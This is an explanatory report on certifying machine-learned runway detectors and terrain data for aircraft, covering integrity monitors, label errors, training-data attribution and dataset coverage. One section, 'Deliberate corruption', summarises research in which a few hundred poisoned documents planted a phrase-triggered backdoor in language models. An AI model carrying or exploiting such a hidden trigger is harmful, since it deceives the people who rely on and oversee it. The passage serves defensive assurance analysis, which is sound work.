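Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level, the altitude adviser for which the FAA accepted a method of compliance, was a deliberately low-risk trial. Its level D rating let Collins and the FAA concentrate on the new kinds of evidence. The agreed method applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum standards for equipment. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the assurance requirements for the network were not relaxed, even though it was only a small part of a larger program.

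The function was also unusually easy to test, because engineers can in principle run the algorithm that the network replaces on any inputs and compare the answers. There is no such algorithm for finding the corners of a runway in a photograph, so someone has to know independently where they are. The case is therefore little guide to what the FAA would accept as proof that a camera model's test labels are right.

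The FAA planned to draft a policy statement and a memo on machine learning by the end of 2024, and to issue position papers on particular uses in early 2026. It is unclear whether the agency has published any of them. The roadmap gives no date for an advisory circular or for a proposed industry standard on validating black-box algorithms. It suggests that regulators might agree on methods for high-criticality systems in three to five years, which would be 2027 to 2029. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still called for new standards and certification processes.

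Until then, the FAA wants to gain experience where accidents would do less harm. It thinks level D may be appropriate for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. That would not help the airliner-sized cargo aircraft that lands by camera.

### Checking terrain data against the ground

Researchers have long proposed in-flight safeguards against bad stored data. Around 2000, a group from Ohio University and NASA was working on synthetic vision, which can make wrong terrain look convincing. In *Real-Time Integrity Monitoring of Stored Geo-Spatial Data*, Young, Harrah and Uijt de Haag (2002) considered full validation of a terrain database too expensive. They also expected any integrity stated for such data to cover only its processing, not the original survey. They therefore proposed looking for errors during flight.

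Uijt de Haag, Sayre and colleagues (2001), in *Flight Test Results of a Synthetic Vision Elevation Database Integrity Monitor*, describe a monitor that uses satellite positioning and a radar altimeter. It works out the height of the ground below in the same way as terrain-referenced navigation, and compares the result with the stored terrain height. If pᵢ is the difference at reading i, the test statistic is

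T = (1/σ²) Σ pᵢ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference when nothing is wrong. It was about 18.9 metres in these tests, nearly all of it from normal errors in the database.

The group added up 50 readings, one per second. With only normal errors, each term averages 1, so T should be around 50 and follow a known curve, the chi-square distribution. Engineers choose an acceptable chance of a false alarm and read the threshold off the curve. For a chance of 1 in 10,000, the threshold is 96. If the monitor ran a fresh test every 50 seconds, that would mean about one false alarm in 140 flying hours.

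To find out what the monitor can miss, suppose that every stored height is wrong by the same amount, μ. On average, T then rises by

λ = Nμ²/σ²

where N is the number of readings. Engineers choose an acceptable chance of missing the error and calculate the smallest μ that meets it. Uijt de Haag and colleagues chose 1 in 10 million, which gives about 34 metres. An error of 18 metres would set off the alarm only about half the time.

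A stricter limit on false alarms makes small errors harder to detect. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1 in a million would raise the threshold to about 113 and the smallest reliably detectable error to about 37 metres. A stricter limit on missed errors also raises the smallest detectable error, although one sentence in the paper has this backwards. More accurate terrain data would make a much larger difference. With heights from the Space Shuttle's radar survey, for which the group put σ at about 10.9 metres, the smallest detectable error would fall to about 20 metres.

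Young and colleagues expected the strictest uses of synthetic vision to tolerate about a 1-in-a-billion chance of dangerously misleading information. Even if one flight in a hundred crossed terrain with a 34-metre error in its data, the monitor would miss the error on about one flight in a billion. But this calculation assumes that the 50 differences are independent, and neighbouring heights from the same survey are often wrong together.

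The group flew the monitor on a DC-3 during approaches in Ohio and North Carolina. It never raised an alarm when the terrain database gave heights every 3 arc-seconds, or about 90 metres, but it raised several over rough ground when the spacing was 30 arc-seconds. Both databases had the same stated accuracy, but this applied only at the grid points, and the ground between them could be much higher or lower than a straight line from one point to the next. These flights tested the monitor for false alarms, while the 34-metre figure comes from calculation.

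Looking straight down also gives a late warning. An airliner approaching at 140 knots covers 3.6 kilometres in 50 seconds, so it may already have passed the ground whose mapped heights are wrong when the alarm sounds. Young and colleagues proposed using the aircraft's weather radar to check the ground ahead, which would also make sideways errors in the map easier to detect. In *The Application of LIDAR to Synthetic Vision System Integrity*, Campbell, Uijt de Haag and colleagues (2003) turned to lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

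A mismatch doesn't reveal whether the sensor or the database is wrong, so the monitor warns the pilot in either case. If both are wrong in the same way, they match, and the monitor can't detect the error.

### A fallback for a learned function

Run-time assurance goes further than a warning by handing control to a simpler system. *GURU* (2026), a proposal for automating mission-critical engineering, summarises a common design called the Simplex architecture. An unverified, high-performance component controls the system until the system approaches its safe limits, and a decision module then switches to a verified fallback. Auto GCAS is similar, but it takes over from a pilot.

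The obvious fallback for a camera-guided landing is a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away. Conventional software can fly a go-around without having to find the runway in a camera image.

The FAA's roadmap lists questions that research on such designs should answer: how do engineers know they designed the monitor correctly, how confident can they be that the backup is safe, and if the backup can guarantee safety, why not use it all the time? When the backup is a go-around, it can't be used all the time because it doesn't land the aircraft. The uncrewed cargo aircraft would climb away, come round again and face the same runway with the same camera. It therefore needs a second way to land, such as radio guidance at another airport, and enough fuel to get there.

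A reliable monitor could lower the assurance level the learned part needs. The UK's Military Aviation Authority (2025) accepts that safety monitors developed with traditional techniques can reduce the criticality of an AI component by limiting what the whole system does. EASA does not allow this reduction inside a learned constituent, so a civil manufacturer in Europe would presumably have to keep the monitor outside it. If the detector then dropped from level A to level C, its training data might need only data process assurance level (DPAL) 2, which corresponds to level C.

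### How a monitor recognises a bad prediction

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* describes tests with three monitors around a runway detector. An ODD monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that the aircraft was inside the permitted approach cone. Engineers can verify a rule this simple, but the monitor could not detect fog because the dataset had no weather records.

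An out-of-distribution monitor checked for images unlike the training images. It measured brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edge detail, and rejected any image with an extreme value. If the cut-off excludes the most extreme 1 percent for each measure, up to 4 percent of ordinary images will be rejected, and a landing system that went around after each one would be of little use.

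The last monitor, called out-of-model-scope, examined values inside the network. During development it recorded these values for correct detections and set numerical boundaries around them, and in use it flagged detections whose values fell outside them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a related check on whether the network's internal representation of the scene contains the features its answer relies on. This check would complement the other kinds of monitor.

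A monitor that learns what is normal from the training set takes on that set's faults. If wrong labels make bad detections count as correct, the monitor's boundaries will include those detections. The range of views in the set also matters. Only about 64 percent of the 12,212 LARD training images in the experiment were inside the approach cone, so the group removed the rest before training. An out-of-distribution monitor fitted to the full set would have treated views from outside the cone as normal.

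### Checking the camera against a surveyed runway

A stronger check uses information that the model did not produce. Satellite navigation receivers use such a check, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the measured distances agree on one position. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts RAIM to runway corners.

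Their model predicts where each corner is in the image and how uncertain each prediction is. Software then finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the predictions, given the corners' surveyed coordinates. It projects the surveyed corners into the image from that position and attitude and measures how far each one falls from its prediction. It then divides each distance by the predicted uncertainty, squares the results and adds them up to get a statistic much like the one for terrain.

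Four corners provide eight image coordinates, and estimating position and attitude uses six, so only two are left for checking. With two spare measurements, the chi-square threshold for a false-alarm probability P is −2 ln P, or about 18.4 for 1 in 10,000. Each extra runway marking would add two measurements, but the European data catalogue sets no accuracy or integrity class for the positions of markings.

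In one example, the model placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position could make that prediction fit the real runway, so the statistic far exceeded the threshold. When Valentin and colleagues introduced the same error into their validation images, the faulty cases separated clearly from the normal ones. The check still relies partly on the model, since uncertainty estimates that are too large will hide its mistakes. The images came from the LARD dataset, and the group says real-world images need further study.

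The method also fails when all the corners share the same error, as they would after the calibration fault that moved every label 6 pixels to the left. The software could fit the shifted corners almost perfectly with a heading that is wrong by 0.1 degrees, so the check would pass. Only an independent heading measurement accurate to better than 0.1 degrees would expose the error.

Errors in the surveyed coordinates can go undetected in the same way. Suppose rounding has moved an east-west runway 15 metres north in the database. Its shape is unchanged, so the corners still fit, but the aircraft's calculated position is 15 metres out. If the landing path comes from the correct official survey, the aircraft will aim 15 metres to the side of the centreline, on a runway that may extend only 22.5 metres on either side of it. Satellite navigation might reveal the error, but it may be jammed, and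 the camera is supposed to provide position independently of it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* points out that redundant sources are hard to find for vision tasks because neural networks have no straightforward alternative.

The surveyed runway corners that the monitor uses are aeronautical data, so DO-200B already covers them. If only the monitor's check stops a wrong prediction from causing a crash, the corners need DPAL 1, which is manageable for a few coordinates per runway.

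But the training labels may come from the same coordinates the monitor uses. Suppose an airport has shortened its runway by 184 metres and the database still has the old length. A detector that correctly finds the new end will set off the monitor. If the detector learned that runway from labels calculated with the old coordinates, it may put the end where the database does. The monitor then won't raise an alert, even though the aircraft is planning its stop using 184 metres of runway that no longer exist. Using different surveys for the labels and the monitor would make this less likely, unless both surveys predated the change.

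## Can harm be assigned to a single training example?

Grading data by harm assumes that an engineer can work out what harm one wrong value would cause. If a mountain's stored height is 1,000 metres too low, an engineer can list the routes that pass it and judge what would happen to a flight on each one.

Nobody can follow a wrong training label in this way. At each step of training, the algorithm takes a small batch of examples and adjusts all the model's parameters at once:

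θ ← θ − (η/B) Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where B is the number of examples in the batch, η sets the size of the step, and ∇L is the direction in which the cost rises fastest. A wrong label yᵢ changes one term of the sum. In a batch of 128 it has a 1/128 share in a small change to every parameter, and thousands of later steps partly undo that change or build on it. Picard and colleagues call the relation between a dataset's characteristics and the learned system's compliance with its requirements "notoriously complex and difficult to establish".

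The harm a wrong label does depends largely on the other labels. An annotator's careless mistakes are mostly unrelated to one another, but a bad survey coordinate shifts hundreds of labels in the same direction, and an attacker can choose errors that reinforce each other.

### Independent mistakes mostly cancel out

Models can learn from very inaccurate labels if the mistakes are independent. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added randomly labelled images to a correctly labelled set. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90 percent of the test digits correctly after training with 100 random labels for every clean one. A random label is right one time in ten, so only about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, barely more than if all of them had been random. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs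 in ten categories, accuracy stayed above 85 percent with ten random labels for every clean one.

The parameter updates from wrong labels point in many directions and nearly cancel, while those from correct labels add up. Accuracy stayed high even when the wrong labels favoured particular digits, as long as the correct label was still the most common. But the network needed more clean examples as the noise grew. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean examples when there were ten noisy labels per clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

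*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows without limit, provided the probability of a wrong label is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, almost 90 percent of the labels can be wrong. The proof assumes that the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes.

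A runway label is a position, so here the errors cancel by averaging. Suppose that n similar images have labels with independent errors of typical size σ, plus an error b that they all share. A model that in effect averages over these images has a mean squared error of about

b² + σ²/n

Averaging over 400 images reduces independent errors of 6 pixels to 6/√400, or 0.3 pixels, but a 6-pixel error shared by all the images stays at 6 pixels however many there are.

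*Narrowing the Gap* (2022) reports that errors in hand-drawn boxes are mostly centred on zero and grow with object size. Adding such errors to the training labels still made detectors noticeably worse at locating objects, so real models don't fully average them out.

More recent figures come from pose estimation, which finds body joints in a picture much as a landing system finds runway corners. In *Toward Reliable Infant Pose Estimation*, Cardinale, Moccia and colleagues (2026) used about 14,000 images from COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. They displaced some of the joint labels at random, trained a network and tested it on clean labels. The network's average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.633 with 10 percent of the labels displaced, 0.544 with 20 percent and 0.522 with 40 percent, so quadrupling the share of displaced labels lowered the score by about a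 sixth.

The group also tried deleting labels that an automatic check flagged as wrong. This raised the score to 0.618 at the 20 percent level but lowered it to 0.601 at the 10 percent level, because the check discarded too many good labels. A developer whose labels are already fairly clean could therefore make a detector worse by cleaning them further.

One label among thousands can contribute only slightly to such losses. Cook and Klawa (2025), who work in the data-labelling trade, provide indirect evidence in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*. Models they trained on 20 to 40 percent of a curated dataset matched or beat models trained on all of it. If a developer can leave out most of the labels without hurting performance, a mistake in one of them is unlikely to matter, unless it belongs to one of the few examples of a rare scene.

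### Errors that many labels share

Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training*, compared how random and systematic labelling errors affect the same network. Their data were 500 ultrasound images of the heart with hand-drawn outlines of three structures. They altered the outlines in some of the training and validation images, either at random or consistently, such as by always drawing them too small. Random errors had surprisingly little effect. Systematic errors did clearly more damage, though the network still performed well when up to about half of the images were affected.

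*Label noise in segmentation networks* (2021), an earlier experiment on tumour outlines, found much the same. Cropping the same side off every tumour in the training labels did more harm than cropping a random part. But even when the same half of every tumour was missing, the score fell by only 5 to 8 percent.

Systematic label errors evidently don't always ruin a model, and the choice of cost function may be part of the reason. If a fifth of the labels for similar images are 6 pixels too far left and the rest are correct, training on squared error pulls predictions toward the mean of the labels, which is 1.2 pixels off. Training on absolute error pulls them toward the median, which the faulty fifth doesn't move. This protection is lost once most of the labels are faulty, as they would be after a calibration fault in the only camera.

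Classification results are less reassuring. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites accuracy losses of up to about 20 percent when 20 percent of labels are wrong and the errors are concentrated in particular classes. This is hard to reconcile with the robustness that Rolnick and colleagues found. One likely reason for the difference is that they added wrong labels to a fixed stock of correct ones, whereas in most datasets each wrong label replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct examples did more damage than adding noisy ones.

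Systematic errors also occur in datasets that researchers use every day. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, examined boxes that annotators had drawn around vehicles in laser scans. A rotating scanner takes about a tenth of a second to sweep the scene, and in that time a car at motorway speed moves 3 metres. The annotators had apparently fitted each box to laser points from one moment and given it the timestamp of another. In ten sequences from each of three datasets, boxes were up to 2.5 metres out of place. The errors lay mainly along the direction of travel and tended to grow with speed. The boxes were mostly too far ahead in one dataset and too far behind in the other two.

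An inspector checking one of these boxes would see that it fits the laser points well. People can find the fault only by comparing the times or noticing that the errors are all in the same direction. An aircraft on approach at 140 knots covers 2.2 metres in 30 milliseconds, so a 30-millisecond timing fault would shift its recorded position by about that distance in every image.

Faults also cluster in the LARD runway images. Bougacha and colleagues planned roughly 30,000 images from each of five sources. After generation and cleaning, about 26,000 remained from Microsoft's Flight Simulator and about 18,000 from Bing Maps. Typical reasons for rejection were camera positions inside a hillside, missing runway markings, and runways whose surface rose and fell every few tens of metres. A faulty surface spoils every image of that runway from that source, so it makes sense to reject those images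 together.

Human errors may be partly systematic too. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes errors in hand-drawn boxes to the annotators' fatigue, so that the error depends on who drew the box and hardly at all on the picture. Its method therefore treats all the boxes the same way. During training, it compares each prediction with the original box, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one, and counts the best match. This improved several detectors, which shows that a correction for a whole dataset can work without anyone knowing which boxes are wrong. It doesn't prove that fatigue caused the errors, since a more forgiving loss function might also help with other kinds of error.

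When developers of landing systems calculate labels from coordinates and camera positions, they remove annotators' scattered errors, which largely cancel out, but leave errors that many labels share. The calculated labels will usually be more accurate, but the errors that remain are the more damaging kind.

Automatic checks also have more trouble with shared errors, because the model starts to learn them as correct. Cardinale and colleagues swapped the left and right joint labels in some of their images of infants and measured how well their method found the swaps. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of bad labels found with the share of alarms that were correct, fell from 0.894 to 0.699 as the proportion of swaps rose from 10 to 40 percent. For random displacements, it stayed at about 0.9.

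### Deliberate corruption

All these experiments assume that nobody is trying to make the model fail. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of deliberately corrupted documents. With 250 such documents, models of every size acquired a hidden fault that showed only when a particular phrase appeared. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the corrupted documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

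Accidental errors matter less as clean data are added, but the attacker's examples kept their effect. A limit on the percentage of wrong labels, a natural way to write a data requirement, would therefore give little protection against an attacker.

The experiment used language models, and the number for a runway detector could be much higher or lower. As an illustration, if 250 of the 110,000 LARD images were corrupt, an inspector who checked 1,000 at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding none. More typically, the inspector would find two or three and might well take them for ordinary mistakes.

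Grading the corrupted documents one at a time would not make sense either. Removing any one of the 250 would presumably have made no difference, so an assessor who judged each document by itself would find no harm in any of them, even though the group caused harm. The useful information about such a group is who supplied it and who was able to change it.

### Tracing an output back to its examples

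Researchers have methods for estimating how much each training example contributed to an output. The quantity they are after is easy to define. If D is the dataset, z an example in it and x a new image, the influence of z on the output for x is

I(z, x) = f(x; θ(D)) − f(x; θ(D without z))

or the difference between a model trained with the example and one trained without it. Calculating this directly for 110,000 images would take 110,000 extra trainings, so the practical methods approximate it from the model's gradients.

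A bigger difficulty is that training involves chance. The parameters start from random values and the examples arrive in random order, so training twice on the same dataset can produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore redefine an example's influence as its effect on the distribution of models that training might produce. They find that some examples change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average.

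Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, found that randomness in training often masks the influence of a single example. They advise trusting influence estimates only in the few cases where one training example consistently affected a test result. *f-INE* (2025) shows that three well-known methods of estimating influence give inconsistent scores when only the order of the training examples changes. Deleting the examples with the worst scores might therefore not improve the next model.

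Some invented figures show the scale of the problem. Suppose that removing one label moves a predicted runway corner by 0.01 pixels, while retraining with a new random start typically moves it by 0.5 pixels. To distinguish an effect δ from random variation σ with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about

n = 2 (1.96 σ/δ)²

trainings with the label and as many without it. Here that comes to about 19,000 of each.

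*MAGIC* (2025) avoids this problem by fixing the random choices in training, so that the remaining differences between models come only from the data. The method can then predict almost perfectly how one particular model would change if the weight of an example changed. This suits aviation, where the regulator approves one frozen model and what another training run might have produced doesn't matter. A developer who had stored the starting values and the order of the examples could use the method to estimate which images contributed to a particular bad detection.

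That would be useful in an investigation, but it could not supply a grade, because DO-200B requires the grade before processing starts and influence can be estimated only after training. Each estimate also applies to only one output. To find the worst effect of a label, an engineer would have to search every view of every runway in the operational design domain (ODD), and repeat the search after each retraining.

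### How often perception labels are wrong

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, by Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), provides the best recent measurements. They had people relabel four widely used datasets, with at least 11 annotators judging each object, and compared the new labels with the originals. KITTI and Cityscapes contain street scenes, while COCO and Pascal VOC contain everyday photographs. The first three columns cover only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class the annotators largely agreed on. The last column also includes small and doubtful objects.

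| Dataset | Missing | Misplaced | Wrong class | All errors, including small and doubtful objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 12% |
| COCO | 7.3% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 66% |
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 78% |
| Pascal VOC | 2.4% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 19% |

The percentages are relative to the number of original labels. Some of the differences reflect the original labelling rules. In KITTI, for example, parts of the images were deliberately left unlabelled. Experts who checked a sample of images found that between 4 and 12 percent of the visible objects were still missing from the new labels.

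Software can help find label errors, but it misses many. The best method in the group's comparison, also one of the simplest, lists the detector's predictions that match no label, most confident first. On KITTI it found 62 percent of the errors, and 57 percent of its alarms were correct. On Cityscapes the figures were 44 and 28 percent. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by many of the same researchers, found that at least 18 percent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best methods missed up to 66 percent of the errors.

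*Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that looks for labels inconsistent with those of similar images. The method reliably found wrong classes, but position errors remained hard to detect. This limits its use for a runway detector, which has hardly any classes to confuse and whose safety depends on position.

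Runway datasets should have lower error rates than these, because runways are large and an approach image rarely shows more than a few. But even in the cleanest dataset in the table, nearly 6 percent of the labels on clearly visible objects are wrong, and a safety claim about rare failures needs a test set with a far lower error rate.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A wrong test label changes the verdict on one trial, and anyone can calculate what that does to the result.

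Changing enough labels can change which detector scores best. When Penquitt and colleagues scored detectors against their new labels for KITTI, YOLOv8-L fell from 74.7 to 26.7 points out of 100. Grounding DINO, a more general model, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and moved from fourth place to first. KITTI's original annotation rules explain part of this, because a detector trained on its labels learns to ignore whatever the annotators ignored. On the other datasets, the scores changed much less and the order of the models stayed nearly the same.

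Smaller errors also matter. Justo Miro and colleagues randomly shifted the test boxes of one driving dataset by about as much as the errors they had measured. A leading detector's score fell from 30.5 to 26.0, a drop almost twice the 2.3-point margin by which it had overtaken its predecessor.

Researchers who only want to know which of two methods is better can often tolerate doubt about the accuracy of the test labels. *Zero to Hero* (2026), on estimating the position and orientation of objects, reports that its method beat two others on both the original test labels and a replacement set, even though the experiment could not establish which set was more accurate. But a regulator needs to know how often the detector fails, which requires accurate labels.

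Suppose a developer wants to show that a detector fails on fewer than 1 in 100,000 landings. That is close to the limit for a major failure, if a landing counts as one flight hour. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence this chance must be no more than 5 percent, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 10⁻⁵, the developer needs about 300,000 trials without a single failure.

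Now suppose that 0.1 percent of the test labels are wrong, a far lower error rate than in any dataset in the table. A perfect detector would then disagree with about 300 labels. A detector that fails on exactly 1 landing in 100,000 would add three real failures, too few to detect because a count of 300 normally varies by about 17 in either direction. From the raw count, the developer can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.1 in 1,000, which is 110 times the target.

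To do better, people must decide for each disagreement whether the model or the label is wrong. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, drawing a box and having many people check it took just under four minutes of annotators' time. At that rate, 300 disagreements would take about 19 hours, compared with 19,000 hours for all 300,000 labels. If every disagreement is a labelling error, the claim holds. If one is a real failure, the developer can claim only 1.6 in 100,000, and would need about 474,000 trials with no second failure to get back to the target.

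The adjudicators shouldn't know which answer came from the model, because suggestions can sway them. When Penquitt and colleagues suggested a class to annotators for kitchen objects in COCO, the probability assigned to that class rose by about 17 percentage points. Suggestions had no such effect on KITTI.

Adjudication cannot find cases in which the model and the label are wrong in the same way. Such cases are extremely rare if the errors are independent, because a model that fails once in 100,000 trials would hardly ever fail on one of the 300 mislabeled examples, but they may be the norm if the errors are shared. If the training labels had the same fault as those 300 test labels and the model learned it, the test would count 300 real failures as successes. The developer would report fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 landings when the true rate was 1 in 1,000. Cook and Klawa showed that systematic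 errors in both the training and the validation labels can make a bad model look good.

Checking a sample of the agreements would help little, because ruling out a hidden rate of 1 in 100,000 would again take about 300,000 checks. The practical remedy is a second, independent set of labels, such as positions calculated from a different survey and a different navigation system. Software can compare the two sets for every image, and people can review only the discrepancies.

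The trials must also be independent, and successive images of one approach are not. *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026) describes a runway detector trained and tested on real approaches by day and night. Its 683 test images come from only 38 approaches at 10 airports. If the detector made no mistakes and each approach counted as one trial, the test could show only that it fails on fewer than about 8 percent of approaches. If approaches to the same airport tend to succeed or fail together, there are only ten trials, and the limit rises to 26 percent. The paper gives no failure rate of this kind, and the test suits its purpose of comparing designs. But a developer who needed 300,000 independent approaches would have to find almost 8,000 times as many as this test used, and they would also have to cover the right conditions.

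### Which data can carry a grade of their own

Values that many labels depend on, such as a runway corner or a camera's mounting angle, can each have a grade. Developers can count the labels that an error in one of these values would make wrong and calculate how far each would move, even though nobody can predict the error's effect on the model. Terrain heights and runway coordinates that the aircraft uses in flight can keep their individual grades under DO-200B.

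A test label can be graded too, because its effect on the safety claim can be calculated. In a test of 300,000 landings, a label that hides one real failure leads the developer to claim a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 when the evidence supports no better than 1.6 in 100,000. A label that wrongly records a failure is less dangerous, because it makes the detector look worse than it is and adjudication will expose it.

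An ordinary training image or label can be graded only as part of a batch. Each batch should contain data that could go wrong together, such as all the images from one camera, flight, survey, image tool or labelling contractor. Most images belong to several batches and would take the strictest grade among them. To allow for deliberate corruption, the developer would also have to group the data by who could have altered them.

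A faulty batch of labels, unlike a single faulty label, often has an effect large enough to measure. A developer could deliberately shift all the labels from one camera by 6 pixels, retrain the model and see how far its predicted corners move. If they move by a whole pixel and retraining normally moves them by half a pixel, the same formula that gave 19,000 trainings now gives two with the fault and two without. The developer could then work out how a one-pixel error would affect the aircraft's calculated position, and the safety assessment could put that error in a failure category, as it does for an error in a terrain height. The result would apply only to the kind of fault tested, and the developer would have to repeat the experiment if the model or the dataset changed substantially.

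A rare scene may be the exception. If the training set has only one image of a snow-covered runway with the sun behind it, there are no similar images to offset a wrong label. That image is in effect a batch of one, so it is worth having a second person label it even if the rest of the set is labelled only once.

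## Can a dataset be checked for truth and completeness?

If a dataset has only one image of a snowy runway, a second person can check its label, but this check can't establish whether one such image is enough or whether some other kind of scene is missing.

Truth and completeness are both easier to check in aeronautical data. Engineers who doubt a mountain's stored height can send a surveyor to measure it again, and they can check that a database contains every runway in France by comparing it with the official list. Honeywell's *Runway Alerts* (2020), a notice to users of its terrain-warning system, lists airports and runways that have changed since the latest database came out. IATA, the airlines' trade association, warns that if a runway is missing from an old database, pilots taking off from it may hear that they are on a taxiway, and may get no alert when they need one.

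A developer can check the labels on runway images by surveying the runway again and recalculating them, but nobody can go back and measure the haze on the morning of the flight. There is also no list of all foreseeable approaches to compare the images with.

### Completeness as coverage

EASA therefore defines a complete dataset as one that covers the whole operational design domain (ODD) as thoroughly as the data quality requirements specify. A dataset is representative if its key characteristics occur about as often as they will in service. Both definitions appear in the MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the final report of a research project for the agency.

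In practice, a developer chooses parameters that describe a scene, sets limits for each, and decides how often each value should occur. The developer then collects or generates examples and looks for gaps. Cappi and colleagues worked through these steps for the original LARD runway dataset, starting with six parameters for the aircraft's position and attitude:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point, measured along the centreline | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
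| Vertical path angle | 2.2° to 3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Up to 4° either side |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | Up to 10° either side |
| Pitch | 8° nose-down to level |
| Roll | Up to 10° either way |

The aiming point is 300 metres beyond the runway threshold. Taken literally, the shortest distance in the range puts the aircraft's nose about 150 metres past the threshold, with the nearest runway corners behind the camera. But the group requires the whole runway to be visible, so no valid image can exist in part of the range. Setting limits one parameter at a time often allows such impossible combinations. The developer has to identify and exclude these combinations, or they will look like gaps in the data.

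The group narrowed the ODD as the work went on. It required the runway to have striped threshold markings and to be completely unobstructed. It then chose Google Earth Studio to generate the images. The tool could not produce bad weather or realistic night scenes, so the group restricted the whole landing system to clear daylight, a limit it did not consider critical. It later added Microsoft Flight Simulator to its image generator, which made the restriction unnecessary.

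Narrowing the ODD is legitimate if the aircraft will stay out of the excluded conditions. But it also lets a developer make an incomplete dataset complete without adding any images. The risk then passes to whoever must keep the aircraft away from clouds and darkness. ISO 34503, a road-vehicle standard that Cappi and colleagues draw on, separates the ODD from the conditions a system may actually meet. Nobody can fully specify those conditions, so designers should bring the ODD as close to them as they can and switch the system off outside it.

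Real-world conditions also have to be expressed as image properties, such as a range of contrast and brightness for mist. The required distribution may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal, for example, have different weather.

### What the checks on the runway images found

Cappi and colleagues then plotted the dataset against the requirements. Aircraft positions in the training set filled the whole approach cone, and those in the smaller test set were also well spread. Runways appeared mostly near the middle of the picture and rarely at the top or bottom, which the group traced to the pitch limits and the cropping of the watermark. In the real images, runways sat slightly towards the bottom right, apparently because of the cameras' position in the cockpit.

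The plots also showed that few images had the runway filling much of the picture. The group warned that this might bias the model when the aircraft is close to landing. At that point, little time remains to correct a mistake.

To check whether the training images were representative, the group compared them with the test set, which it assumed accurately represented the ODD. A weakness of this method is that nearly all the images in both sets came from the same generator, so the sets were likely to match, and any scene the generator could not produce would be missing from both. The 103 real images are a more independent reference, but they are few, and the group had to use the time left until landing as a rough substitute for distance.

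### How many combinations are enough?

Plotting each parameter separately can hide missing combinations. For example, a dataset may have many images taken in low sun and many taken in steep banks, but none taken in both conditions at once.

Suppose a developer adds the sun's elevation and the visibility to the six geometric parameters and divides each of the eight into five bands. This gives 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations. LARD 2.0, the 2026 version of the dataset, has 110,000 images, which could cover at most 28 percent of the combinations. If each image had a random combination, the images would cover about a quarter, and covering every combination would take about 5.3 million images on average.

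A more modest aim, common in software testing, is to cover every pair of values. Eight parameters form 28 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 combinations of bands, which makes 700 in total. One image covers 28 of these at once, so at least 25 images are necessary. A simple design with 125 images is sufficient. Number the bands from 0 to 4, let a, b and c run through all 125 combinations, and set the eight parameters to

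a, b, c, a + b, a + c, b + c, a + 2b, a + b + c

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. Every pair of values then occurs exactly five times. Even 300 images with random combinations would almost certainly cover all the pairs.

Covering every pair of values takes few images because it leaves out most combinations of three. Suppose a is the distance to the runway, b the sun's elevation and a + b the roll angle. Choosing the first two fixes the third, so only 25 of the 125 possible combinations of distance, sun and roll occur. A detector that fails only in a steep bank, close to the runway, in low sun could pass because no image shows that case. Covering every combination of three parameters requires at least 125 images, and each parameter added to the combination multiplies that minimum by five.

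One image per combination is also very little evidence of how often the detector fails there. By the calculation used earlier for landings, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 in a single combination would take about 3,000 independent images without a failure.

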